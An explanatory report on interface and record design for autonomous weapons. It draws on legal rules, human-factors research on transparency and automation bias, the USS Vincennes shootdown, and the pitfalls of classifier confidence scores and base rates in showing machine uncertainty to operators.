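# What autonomous weapons should show their operators, tell their commanders and record for investigators

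## Autonomous weapons and the people who receive their data

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The Congressional Research Service (2026), the research arm of the US Congress, notes that states have not agreed on an international definition. The definitions in use are nevertheless similar. The US military defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. UN guidance, as summarised in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), adds that the weapon identifies the targets. A person still sets the weapon's limits and switches it on, but nobody picks the individual targets.

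The Russian V2U drone is an example. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes it as fully autonomous. CSIS also holds that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a machine that takes a goal and works out the route, the target and the method of attack for itself. The two statements are hard to reconcile, though the definition above requires only that a weapon select and attack targets. CSIS gives no figure for how often V2Us choose their own targets.

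With a remotely piloted weapon, such as the first-person-view drones used in the war in Ukraine, a person decides what to attack. A pilot steers each drone from a distance, a second person watches the sensor feeds, an engineer prepares the payload and a commander decides whether to attack. CSIS counts three to six people involved in hitting one target with one of these drones.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person decides whether to attack. One example is the Maven Smart System, intelligence and targeting software that the Pentagon made a formal program of record in March 2026. It is not itself an autonomous weapon. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, likewise says that software that detects and classifies a target and leaves the attack to an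 operator has some autonomous functions but is not autonomous as a whole.

CSIS argues that the Pentagon should count command software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without an operator. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the existing terms. The dispute matters for log design because if a server picks the target and the drone only flies to it, a recorder on the drone will capture the flight but not how the target was chosen.

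Remote pilots need data from their weapon to fly it, but an autonomous weapon can operate without sending data to anyone. People receive only the data that its designers arrange to provide, through either the interface or the record. The interface is the set of displays, alerts and controls through which a person receives information from the weapon and acts on it. The record is the stored log of what the weapon sensed, computed and did, and of what people saw and ordered.

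### From sensor to assessment

Suppose a commander sends a drone to spend 20 minutes searching a four-kilometre square for armoured vehicles and to attack the first one it finds. The figures are illustrative, but the sequence is typical of an engagement, meaning a single attack from detection to assessment.

The sensor, a camera, takes 30 pictures a second, or 36,000 over the full search. A classifier, which is software that has learned from labelled images, picks out the objects in each picture and gives each a label and a score between 0 and 1, such as "armoured vehicle, 0.93". With an average of five objects per picture, the search produces 180,000 such results. A decision rule then uses the results to determine whether the drone may attack. It might permit an attack only if the label matches the target list, the score stays above 0.90 for 30 pictures in a row, the object lies inside the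 square, the 20 minutes have not run out and no stop command has arrived. If the rule permits an attack, the drone turns, dives and detonates. The last step is assessment, which means establishing what the attack hit and with what effect. Because the detonation destroys the drone's camera, the evidence has to come from its last transmitted pictures, from another drone or from people on the ground.

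Each step discards information. A picture holds millions of pixels, the classifier's output for an object is a label and a number, and the rule's output is a single bit. A tractor that the classifier scores at 0.93 as an armoured vehicle passes the rule just as a tank would, and the later output doesn't distinguish the two. Only someone with access to data from an earlier step, such as the picture, can catch the mistake.

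### Operator, command centre, investigator

The operator is the person who activates or supervises the weapon and can stop it. Before launch, an operator often has minutes or longer to judge whether the weapon suits the place and the task. After launch, the operator decides whether to let it continue, and the time available depends on its distance from the target and its speed. If a drone starts its dive 600 metres from the target at 30 metres a second, it will arrive in 20 seconds. If the video is delayed by two seconds, and a stop command takes three seconds to reach the drone and make it steer clear, the operator has 15 seconds to notice a problem, understand it and decide what to do. An operator watching five drones may spend most of that time looking at a different one.

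The command centre is the distant headquarters that sets the mission's limits, approves attacks or oversees several operators. Its staff make most of their decisions before the mission, when they may have hours or days to settle the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the acceptable risk to civilians. During the mission they may have minutes to react to something the drone cannot detect, such as a ceasefire or a friendly patrol that has changed its route. They cannot count on a connection to the drone, because electronic warfare, terrain and distance can all cut it, according to CSIS. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, is based on the expectation that US forces in the Indo-Pacific may have to fight without reliable communications.

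An investigator starts work after the event and has days, months or sometimes years to establish what the weapon did, what the people around it knew and could have done, and whether anyone broke the law, since states have a legal duty to investigate suspected war crimes. Engineers need some of the same data sooner, because the next drone on the launcher may have the same fault. Neither can recover data that nobody stored or transmitted.

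### Situation awareness and automation bias

Situation awareness is perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. An operator may perceive a vehicle on the screen without understanding that it is a bus taking people out of a village, or may understand that but fail to project that the bus will reach the target area before the drone does. The situation also includes the weapon's own state, such as its current mode, the object it is tracking and the time left. Puscas notes that a distant operator's whole sensory connection with the machine is through the interface, so the operator can easily remain unaware of anything the screen leaves out.

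Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead a person to act on a wrong output, as when the operator accepts "armoured vehicle, 0.93" although the video shows a tractor. It can also lead a person to miss something because the machine raised no alert, as when the bus is in plain view but the operator does not look because no warning has appeared. Psychologists have measured both kinds of error in experiments since the 1990s. An operator who trusts a weapon too little, by contrast, will abort sound attacks and ignore alerts that deserve attention. Puscas lists over-trust and under-trust as inherent risks and argues that AI makes both worse.

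Most of the research behind such claims concerns automation, the older and more predictable technology of autopilots and car assistance systems. Puscas defends applying it to autonomous systems because users often cannot tell the two kinds of system apart and may face much the same problems with either. That seems fair for findings about attention and trust, but the argument is weaker when a weapon's behaviour changes as it learns, because an operator's experience of the old behaviour may no longer hold.

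### Three legal rules that depend on information

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, including who and what may be attacked. Its main treaty text on attacks is the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the core of the following rules as binding.

The rule of **distinction** allows attacks only on combatants and other military objectives. Soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight may not be attacked, nor may civilians, except while they are taking a direct part in the fighting. Someone therefore has to know what a target is and, if it is a person, what that person is doing. A classifier that recognises rifles provides part of this information, but it does not show whether the person holding the rifle is surrendering.

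**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Estimating the harm requires data on who is nearby and how far the blast reaches. The advantage depends on the military plan, which the drone's cameras cannot measure and which people in the command centre know best.

**Precautions in attack** are duties to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. These duties affect the design of a live data channel more than any other rule, because a person or sensor must detect the change and cancelling requires a working link to the weapon. If a drone has no link after launch, people must do all their checks beforehand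 and set limits tight enough for the results to stay valid until the drone strikes.

### What existing rules ask of interfaces and records

The United States has had a written policy on autonomy in weapons since November 2012, when the Department of Defense issued *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). A short clause requires interfaces to be readily understandable to trained operators, provide traceable feedback on the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A change in 2017 only updated titles and references. The directive's list of possible failures, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, includes human–machine interaction failures and degraded communications alongside malfunctions, jamming and decoys. The directive therefore treated a misleading screen or a lost link as a possible cause of striking the wrong target.

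The January 2023 revision of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* keeps the substance of the earlier interface requirements. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the military must test weapons realistically and set up training for them. The revision also adds the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which call for auditable methods and data sources. It bans no type of autonomous weapon, as War on the Rocks stresses. The interface clause sets no deadline for feedback, specifies nothing for headquarters and does not list what a weapon must store about an attack.

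On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor its operation and outcomes and intervene when something needs correcting. Monitoring operation implies a live channel, and monitoring outcomes implies assessment after the attack, but the order doesn't specify which data to provide. The update was due by 3 September, but in early December the 2023 text was still the latest known public version.

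Practice may lag behind even general rules. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them meant to identify targets automatically. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, although a 2021 Pentagon memo encourages such monitoring. The sample is tiny, some projects were at an early stage, and not all ten are weapons. Still, a team that does not know whether anyone will monitor its system has probably not decided what data the monitors would need.

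The international debate has used a different phrase, "meaningful human control", which the campaign group Article 36 introduced to demand human control over the critical decisions in using lethal force. Puscas finds it more precise than talk of a human "in the loop" but notes that it is still legally and practically ambiguous. War on the Rocks prefers the American phrase, "human judgment", because it emphasises the person who authorises force before the weapon is launched. The choice of phrase affects what data the operator needs. If judgment before launch is enough, the most important display shows the weapon's limits, the target area and the classifier's known weaknesses. Control that lasts until impact requires a live picture and a stop command that works.

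States debate these questions at the UN in a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2019 the group agreed by consensus that human–machine interaction should ensure that any use of autonomous weapons complies with international law. In a more specific summary the following year, its chair wrote that an operator or commander should exercise judgment over the operational context by limiting the weapon's tasks, target profiles, time-frame and area of movement. Under the group's later working draft, known as the rolling text, states would take measures to reduce automation bias among operators. None of this is binding. The group adopted a report in September 2026, which Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, calls heavily watered down in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

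The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Decisions there need consensus. The coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such an instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the United States wanted voluntary norms and Russia, by Løvold's account, would not accept the word "negotiate". In the early hours of the last night, "negotiate" was changed to "elaborate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was removed. Jurist reports that the experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it binds them. Until then, designers have to work from the general law of armed conflict and their own governments' requirements.

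### One set of data, several readers

None of these rules specifies how to divide the data, and sending everything to everyone does not solve the problem. In the drone example, the 180,000 classification results would be excellent evidence of how the system misclassified a tractor as a tank, but an operator with 15 seconds can use perhaps one or two of them. The designer therefore shows the operator only a box around the vehicle, a label and a countdown, which is sensible for the operator during those 15 seconds.

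If the command centre sees the same screen as the operator, staff there may think the operator has checked a label that the operator assumed the machine had established. One classifier's guess then looks like agreement between the machine, the operator and the command centre. Live video would let headquarters staff look for themselves, but it also encourages senior officers to direct a single drone while the operator waits for them. CSIS partly attributes the success of Delta, Ukraine's battlefield-management software, to a focus on what front-line users needed rather than on giving commanders the means to micromanage.

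The operator's screen is also a poor record for investigators. It would show why the operator let the attack proceed, but it would omit the pictures from a few seconds earlier in which the classifier had labelled the same object a tractor.

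## Choosing what the operator sees

For a long time, designers of operators' screens displayed whatever the machine's engineers thought important. Since the 1980s, many have started from the user's work instead. Puscas gives the example of reconnaissance drones, whose operators wanted to "fly the camera". They cared about pointing it at the right place and had little interest in steering the aircraft, so designers removed direct control of roll, pitch and yaw from the interface.

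### Working back from decisions

Mica Endsley, the engineer who formulated the three-part definition of situation awareness, developed goal-directed task analysis, a systematic way to find out what people need to know. An analyst interviews experienced operators about their goals, leaving aside the equipment they use. The analyst breaks each goal into smaller ones, lists the decisions that each requires and turns every decision into a question. For each question, the analyst lists what the operator must perceive, understand and project to answer it. Screen design begins only after these lists are complete.

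For the diving drone in the earlier example, the analysis might produce these entries:

| Decision | Question | Data that answers it | Form the operator can read in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch the drone? | Does the classifier work on this terrain and with the vehicles found here? | Test results from similar places, and known look-alikes such as tractors | A page of figures and sample pictures, since the operator has minutes |
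| Stop the attack? | Is the object really an armoured vehicle? | The current camera picture | An enlarged picture of the object, with the machine's label beside it |
| Stop the attack? | Will civilians be within reach of the blast? | Positions and speeds of nearby people and vehicles | The blast area drawn on the picture, with each moving object's expected position at impact |
| Stop the attack? | Is there still time? | Time to impact, video delay and the delay on a stop command | A countdown to the last moment at which a stop command will work |

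If the screen shows only present positions, the operator has to work out during the dive where a bus will be at impact. The operator could also misread a countdown to impact. A stop command takes three seconds to act, so the clock would still show at least three seconds when the last chance to stop had passed.

The method relies on people who have done the job, and few people have when the weapon is new. Designers may have to interview pilots of remotely controlled drones instead, whose habits come from steering. The analysis also lists the information operators need without ranking it, because priorities change during the mission. For example, an operator needs the classifier's test results before launch but has no use for them during the dive.

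### The abstraction hierarchy in a fighter cockpit

The abstraction hierarchy gives such an inventory a structure. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed describing a system in levels, from its purpose at the top to its physical parts at the bottom. Moving down a level explains how the system does something, and moving up explains why. A designer can then choose how many levels to put on the screen.

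In *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026) of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) used the method to design a display for a fighter pilot who manages several drones from the cockpit. In their concept, planning software proposes missions, the pilot chooses or adapts a plan, and the drones carry it out largely on their own. Each plan assigns drones to particular targets and the pilot approves it, so this is closer to decision support than to an autonomous weapon. The display problem is much the same, though, because the pilot has other work to do and must notice quickly when a plan is going wrong.

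The team, advised by military pilots, arranged the properties of a mission plan in five levels. The top level is the expected success rate of the whole mission. The second level measures risk and compliance with the mission's objectives. The third level divides compliance into tasking, timing and efficient use of resources. It divides risk into danger to the pilot's own aircraft, to the drones and to other friendly forces, plus the risk of a mishap. The fourth level covers functions such as flight and weapon performance, and the fifth covers components such as engines and hydraulics.

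The pilot always sees the top three levels. Bars and percentages show the first two. Icons show the third, in light grey for the desired state, yellow for a moderate deviation and red for a significant one. Clicking an icon opens a panel with data from the lower levels. The timing icon, for example, opens a timeline of every drone's tasks. When the software proposes new plans, the screen shows them beside the current one. In the team's example, a surface-to-air missile system appears near an airfield that eight drones are due to attack. The icons for tasking and for risk to the drones turn red, and the pilot compares two alternative plans on the map and the timeline.

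Ernst and colleagues describe this as a compromise between two older approaches. Ecological interface design always shows every level of the hierarchy, while a "dark" display stays blank until something departs from normal. In simulators, airline and drone pilots using earlier displays of the same type identified faults accurately and rated the displays clear and well organised. The team had not yet evaluated the cockpit version with fighter pilots, so the case for using it in combat still rests on design reasoning.

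### What a simple screen leaves out

One of the team's sample screens shows 60% compliance with objectives, 80% risk and an overall success rate of 40%. The paper describes the first two figures as adding up to the third but gives no formula. The average of 60% compliance and 20% safety (100% minus the 80% risk) is 40%. If the software calculates the rate this way, a plan that achieved none of its objectives at no risk would score 50%, higher than the plan on the screen. The overall rate is easy to read, but it depends on a judgement about how much risk an objective is worth, and the pilot might well have judged differently.

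The measures on the top three levels do not include expected harm to civilians, although Ernst and colleagues say that the human is crucial where a plan needs ethical review. A pilot who has to judge proportionality would need to find the relevant data elsewhere. A grey icon means only that the software has detected no deviation, and it would not detect one if a classifier had confidently labelled a tractor as a tank.

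The usual argument for filtering is that operators have limited attention. Each irrelevant item takes time to reject and makes relevant ones harder to find, so a display should concentrate on mission-relevant information and minimise the rest. Puscas calls this the general rule but reports strong disagreement within cognitive systems engineering, which studies people and machines as a single system. Many experts in the field deny that good interface design can reduce technical and tactical complexity to a manageable level. In their view, a filtered display only hides the complexity. The weapon still has all its modes, dependencies and ways of failing, and the operator first encounters them when something goes wrong.

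This doesn't justify a crowded screen, and Puscas doesn't recommend one. Before operators use the weapon, they need to understand what it can do, where its limits lie and how its behaviour may change. They can learn much of this in training, but not that the weapon changed mode ten seconds ago or has just lost its position fix. A designer can safely leave out a fact that stays true throughout the mission if the operator has already learned it. If the fact can change, leaving it out is safe only when no plausible value would alter the operator's decision. That is a much harder test to meet than "mission-relevant" suggests.

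### Showing the machine's plan, reasons and forecast

An operator also needs to know what the machine is about to do. In 2014 a US Army team, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out a model for deciding what software should disclose about itself. "Agent" here means a robot or program that acts towards a goal. The model has three levels, which match the perceiving, understanding and projecting of situation awareness:

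1. The agent's current state, goals and plan, such as "diving at the vehicle in the box".
2. Its reasoning and the constraints it took into account, such as "matches the target list, inside the permitted area".
3. Its projected outcome, with the chance of success and any uncertainty, such as "impact in 20 seconds, blast reaches the road".

Several experiments have compared displays that contain one, two or all three levels. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews the early ones. In a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues, students worked with a planning agent that proposed which uncrewed vehicles to send and by what route. They performed best with all three levels, accepting more of the good plans and rejecting more of the bad ones, without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload. When Stowers and colleagues repeated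 the experiment with a slightly different screen, participants again performed best with all three levels but took significantly longer to respond.

Slower answers did little harm in that task because nothing happened until the participant chose. With an autonomous weapon, the attack goes ahead while the operator is reading, so an explanation that improves a decision but adds five seconds could use up a third of the time in the drone example.

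In other experiments, extra information eventually stopped helping. Selkowitz and colleagues simulated a robotic mule that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched a virtual landscape for threats while monitoring the robot through its display. Showing the robot's projections alongside its plan and main reason helped participants understand its behaviour and predict its next state. Showing its uncertainty as well did not help further. Workload was the same with every display.

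Wright and colleagues found that an extra detail could worsen operators' decisions. Their participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader recommended changes of route. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw the reason and the age of the report, such as one hour. In the first of two experiments, where participants knew little about the alternative route, seeing the reason alone improved their choices and made them less likely to accept recommendations uncritically, without raising their workload. Participants who also saw the report's age performed about as well as those who saw no reason, yet they reported more trust in the agent than those who saw the reason alone.

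The review's explanation is that an hour-old report is ambiguous, because the fog might have cleared or thickened since, and the display didn't help participants judge which. That seems plausible, and it leaves room for displays that show the age of data and help operators interpret it. In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. The agent's reasons no longer helped participants in general, and they appeared to hurt those who described themselves as prone to complacency.

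*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), a more recent study from the University of Western Australia, separates the effect of an explanation from that of the recommendation it accompanies. 142 students each completed 120 missions, with up to 60 seconds per mission to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. Conditions along the route, such as traffic, changed a vehicle's scores on these measures. One group worked from the map alone, a second also saw the software's final scores as bars, and a third saw the bars with the calculation behind them. Each student did half the missions with a recommendation and half without. The software sometimes missed a condition or miscalculated its effect.

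Recommendations made students faster and more accurate, but worse at telling whether the software's information was correct. The extra information shortened decisions and lowered perceived workload, but it significantly improved accuracy only when a recommendation came with it. Gegoff and colleagues infer that students examined the information more closely when they had no recommendation. On a weapon display, a prominent "armoured vehicle" label that helps the operator in most engagements may also discourage the check that would show the target is a tractor.

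An overall accuracy score can hide this problem. If software is right in 80% of cases, as it was in a later experiment by the same laboratory, someone who always agrees with it will score 80% without catching any mistakes. The most important measure for stopping a wrong attack is the rate of correct rejections, meaning how often people refuse bad advice. Gegoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fuller explanations left that rate unchanged or lowered it, because people became more inclined to agree.

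The evidence as a whole still favours showing some reasons. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes studies in which people accepted more correct proposals and rejected more incorrect ones as transparency rose. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports another experiment with the vehicle task, in which fuller information led to more accurate use of the software, faster correct decisions and lower workload, although stating the software's confidence did not improve accuracy. But many participants in this research were students, the tasks were simulated, and the software was mostly decision support. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to how people read a machine's reasons, but a much weaker guide to whether a soldier will interrupt an attack already under way.

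### Detail on request

A layered display, such as the one in the fighter cockpit, seems to resolve the dilemma, because the screen stays simple and anyone who wants the details can open them. People may also read information more carefully when they have chosen to look at it than when it is always in view.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea in two experiments with the vehicle-selection task. In the first, 73 students completed 150 missions each. For 50 missions, a brief display showed how the software weighted travel time, fuel and discoverability. For another 50, a full display also showed how it had scored each vehicle. For the remaining 50, students chose between the two displays mission by mission. The software recommended the wrong vehicle in a fifth of cases, and students lost more of their bonus for mistakes on missions marked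 high-risk.

Across the two experiments, people who had the choice opened the full display on 41% of missions. They opened it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but a high-risk label made no difference. In these experiments, neither having the choice nor having a permanently full display improved people's use of the software's advice, although the permanently full display made decisions faster. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled these results with the laboratory's earlier work, the permanently full display did improve accuracy.

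The 41% figure may overstate how often operators would ask for details. A pilot study had shown that people were reluctant to ask, so the experimenters made asking as easy as possible, with details that appeared without delay and did not clutter the screen. In an earlier study by other researchers, with a different task, participants asked on 68% of trials, so the rate depends on the set-up. It is more worrying for weapons that the experiment found no effect of risk. Participants looked deeper when they felt unsure, and an operator who is confidently wrong would lack that prompt even when the stakes are high. However, the participants risked only a lost bonus, and soldiers might respond differently to real danger. The best-documented case of people who did not look comes from a warship.

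### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a radar and combat system that could track many aircraft at once but could not identify their type. Aegis supplied the data, but the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire, so the attack was not autonomous. The case is still relevant to autonomous weapons because it shows how people under pressure used a display that contained the correct information. The main source is the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led.

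The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, while the *Vincennes* was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats. Just over seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the missiles' impact. During that time one of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply that books and equipment fell from the desks in its combat information centre.

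The captain and his main assistants sat in front of four screens, each 42 inches square. The screens could show an aircraft's position, course, speed and identity, but not its altitude in real time. Altitude was in what would now be called the lower layer. To see it, an operator had to select the aircraft and find the number among about ten other items on a small text display at the console.

The altitude readouts were correct. The ship's data tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily from take-off, through about 11,000 feet at 15 nautical miles from the ship and 12,950 feet when the ship fired its first missile, to 13,500 feet at impact. Yet from about 15 miles, a petty officer who coordinated the tactical information repeatedly announced over the internal voice circuit that the aircraft was losing height, and by the end he was reportedly shouting. Three others in the room also believed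 this, though perhaps not independently. The senior air-defence officer passed the report to the captain without checking the readout in front of him. Captain Rogers had set his own screens to show the boats and usually left the readouts to his operators, who he thought read them better.

Some people had read the altitude correctly. Earlier in the approach, one officer had noticed the aircraft climbing slowly and called out that it might be a commercial flight. The captain raised a hand in acknowledgement. On the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, the commanding officer saw an altitude of 11,000 feet and, partly for other reasons, judged that the aircraft was not a threat.

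No one knows for certain why the petty officer reported a descent. A psychiatrist and a physiologist called in by the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once he had concluded the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter, he unconsciously distorted new data to fit an attack. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have confused altitude with range, which was falling, or called out ranges that others mistook for altitudes. One witness also misremembered the aircraft's altitude as 7,800 feet, which was the height of the wreck 33 seconds after impact.

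Two other display problems contributed to the belief that the aircraft was an F-14. The device that read aircraft transponders received signals from one area at a time, and that area did not follow the aircraft the operator had selected. The identification supervisor selected the airliner at take-off and left the setting unchanged for almost 90 seconds, so the device was still receiving signals from the airport, where it probably picked up a military code from an aircraft on the ground. The main combat system never attached that code to the airliner. The large screen in front of the air-defence officer also showed the civil airway as a single line, although the airway was 20 miles wide. Flight 655 was just over three miles from the centre line, well inside the airway, but the captain counted that distance as a reason for suspicion.

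Puscas's later account differs from the US Department of Defense inquiry on two important points. Puscas writes that the controllers thought the airliner was descending towards the ship when it was moving away. According to the inquiry, it was climbing but still flying towards the ship. Puscas also attributes the failure partly to over-trust in Aegis, whereas the inquiry indicates that the officers trusted what a colleague told them over a correct display. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

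Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, offers another explanation for the reported descent. Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then changed it to 4131 and reassigned the old number to a US Navy jet far away. When the captain asked about 4474, he received accurate data about the jet instead of the airliner. The inquiry's record partly supports this explanation. About two minutes before the missiles hit, a console operator briefly selected track 4474, which was then 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, close to the speed that Cox says the captain heard. But the published findings don't adopt the explanation, and Fogarty ruled out one type of track mix-up on the data link between ships. The tapes did not preserve the actions at the captain's console, so they could not settle what he had looked at, and the reused number remains only a possible cause.

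Senior officers also disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was, because the aircraft was closing fast, had not answered warnings and could have attacked from its actual altitude.

Even so, Crowe wanted the display changed. Fogarty had recommended an option to put altitude on the large screens and a study of whether the transponder device could follow the selected aircraft automatically. Crowe went further and suggested that the large screens show whether an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending". The captain needed to know whether the aircraft was coming down at him, and he would have seen that in one word on the large screen. To work it out from the console, an operator had to read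 the altitude, remember it, look again a few seconds later and subtract, all during a gun battle.

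## Showing confidence, uncertainty and explanations

If the *Vincennes*'s large screen had shown the word "ascending", it would have been displaying something the ship had measured correctly, whereas the label "armoured vehicle" on a drone operator's screen is a classifier's guess. Designers can show the classifier's confidence score beside the label to help the operator judge how far to rely on it, but the score is easy to misread.

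### How a classifier arrives at 0.91

A classifier built on a neural network calculates a raw number for each possible label. A formula called softmax then converts these numbers into scores that add up to 1, by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number and dividing each result by the total. Suppose a classifier has three labels and calculates 3 for "armoured vehicle" and 0 each for "truck" and "car". "Armoured vehicle" then scores 0.91. If the raw numbers doubled, to 6, 0 and 0, its score would rise to 0.995, although the order of the labels would stay the same. The formula does not ensure that labels scoring 0.91 are right 91% of the time. Training adjusts the network to give the right label a high score on the training pictures, and it can keep pushing the raw numbers up after the network has stopped improving on new pictures.

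Requiring the scores to add up to 1 causes another problem. A classifier with no label for tractors still divides the full 1 among armoured vehicle, truck and car when a tractor appears on camera.

A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a poorly calibrated model that forecasts rain with 90% confidence when it rains on only 70% of those days. To measure calibration, engineers run the system on cases with known answers, group the results by confidence score and compare each group's average score with its share of correct answers. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. When Nizri and colleagues trained a network to forecast rain in Australia, this error was almost nine percentage points. A standard correction, which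 maps each score to the frequency observed in known cases, cut it to less than one point and left accuracy at about 80%.

A well-calibrated classifier can still be useless. If 2% of the objects in an area are armoured vehicles, a classifier that gives every object a score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which objects are the vehicles. Calibration can also fail when conditions change. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) used a classifier that was well calibrated on ordinary photographs. When they added heavy blur, snow or frost, its accuracy fell and its scores became unreliable on the harder images. Smoke, camouflage and battle damage could have the same effect on a drone's classifier.

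### Rare targets and false alarms

Even a good detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a drone examines 1,000 objects, of which 20 are lawful targets. Its detector finds 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. It therefore raises 18 correct alarms (90% of 20) and 49 false ones (5% of 980), so only about 27% of its 67 alarms are correct. Yet it classifies 949 of the 1,000 objects correctly, so its manufacturer could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy.

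The reason is the low base rate, the small share of targets among all the objects. If the manufacturer had tested the same detector on 500 targets and 500 other objects, the detector would have raised 450 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so 95% of its alarms would have been correct.

A change in the base rate also makes calibrated scores inaccurate. In the balanced test, a calibrated score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 that the object is a target. In the area the drone searches, there are 49 other objects for every target instead of one, so the odds fall to 9 to 49, a chance of about 16%. This assumes that targets look the same in the search area as in the test, and that other objects do too.

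Designers can correct for the base rate if they know it, but before a mission they may have only a rough intelligence estimate. If the true number of targets could be from 5 to 50, between 8% and 49% of the alarms will be correct. The example also overstates the detector's ability, because it assumes the detector can recognise lawful targets, whereas a real one recognises only shapes.

### Four ways to display the same doubt

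The table compares four displays for an object that the drone's classifier has labelled an armoured vehicle. The frequency comes from the example above, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Display | Example | What an operator would probably infer | What the operator still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare score | Armoured vehicle, 0.93 | The label has a 93% chance of being right | Whether the score is calibrated for this area |
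| Frequency | In areas like this, 27 of 100 alarms are correct | Most alarms are false, so this one needs checking | Whether this alarm is better or worse than average |
| Ranked list | 1. Armoured vehicle, 0.93; 2. Truck, 0.04; 3. Tractor, 0.03 | The first entry is the answer | Whether the true identity is on the list |
| Competing identifications | Armoured vehicle or tractor | The question is open, so look for a feature that separates the two | How likely each one is |

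People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score if they quickly find out whether the AI was right. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people saw an AI's answer to a visual puzzle with its confidence score and judged whether the answer was right. The puzzle had no solution, so the score was their only clue. With an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten of 50 trials to 87% in the last ten. When the scores were reversed, so that high confidence meant a probable mistake, 44% of participants failed to adapt. Participants got feedback after every answer, whereas a drone operator may wait days to learn what a strike hit, or never find out. The scores also separated right answers from wrong ones unusually well, so someone who used them perfectly would have been right 97% of the time.

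Calibrating the scores may not be enough to change what people do with them. Nizri and colleagues found that people reported much the same trust in calibrated and uncalibrated forecasts. Their decisions followed the forecasts more closely only after the team adjusted the displayed numbers to offset a known tendency to treat high probabilities as lower than stated and low ones as higher. In the team's formula, people treat a stated 90% as about 79%, so a system that has calculated 90% displays a higher figure. On a weapon, this would mean showing the operator a number that the designers know is too high. Following the machine more closely also doesn't necessarily help people catch its mistakes. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a medical study, found that low displayed confidence reduced trust and slowed diagnosis, while high confidence slightly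 but significantly worsened performance.

A frequency has the advantage of including the base rate. There is also some evidence that people take a track record seriously. Nizri and colleagues cite a survey by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's stated and observed accuracy substantially affected people's trust, but the confidence score on each prediction had little effect.

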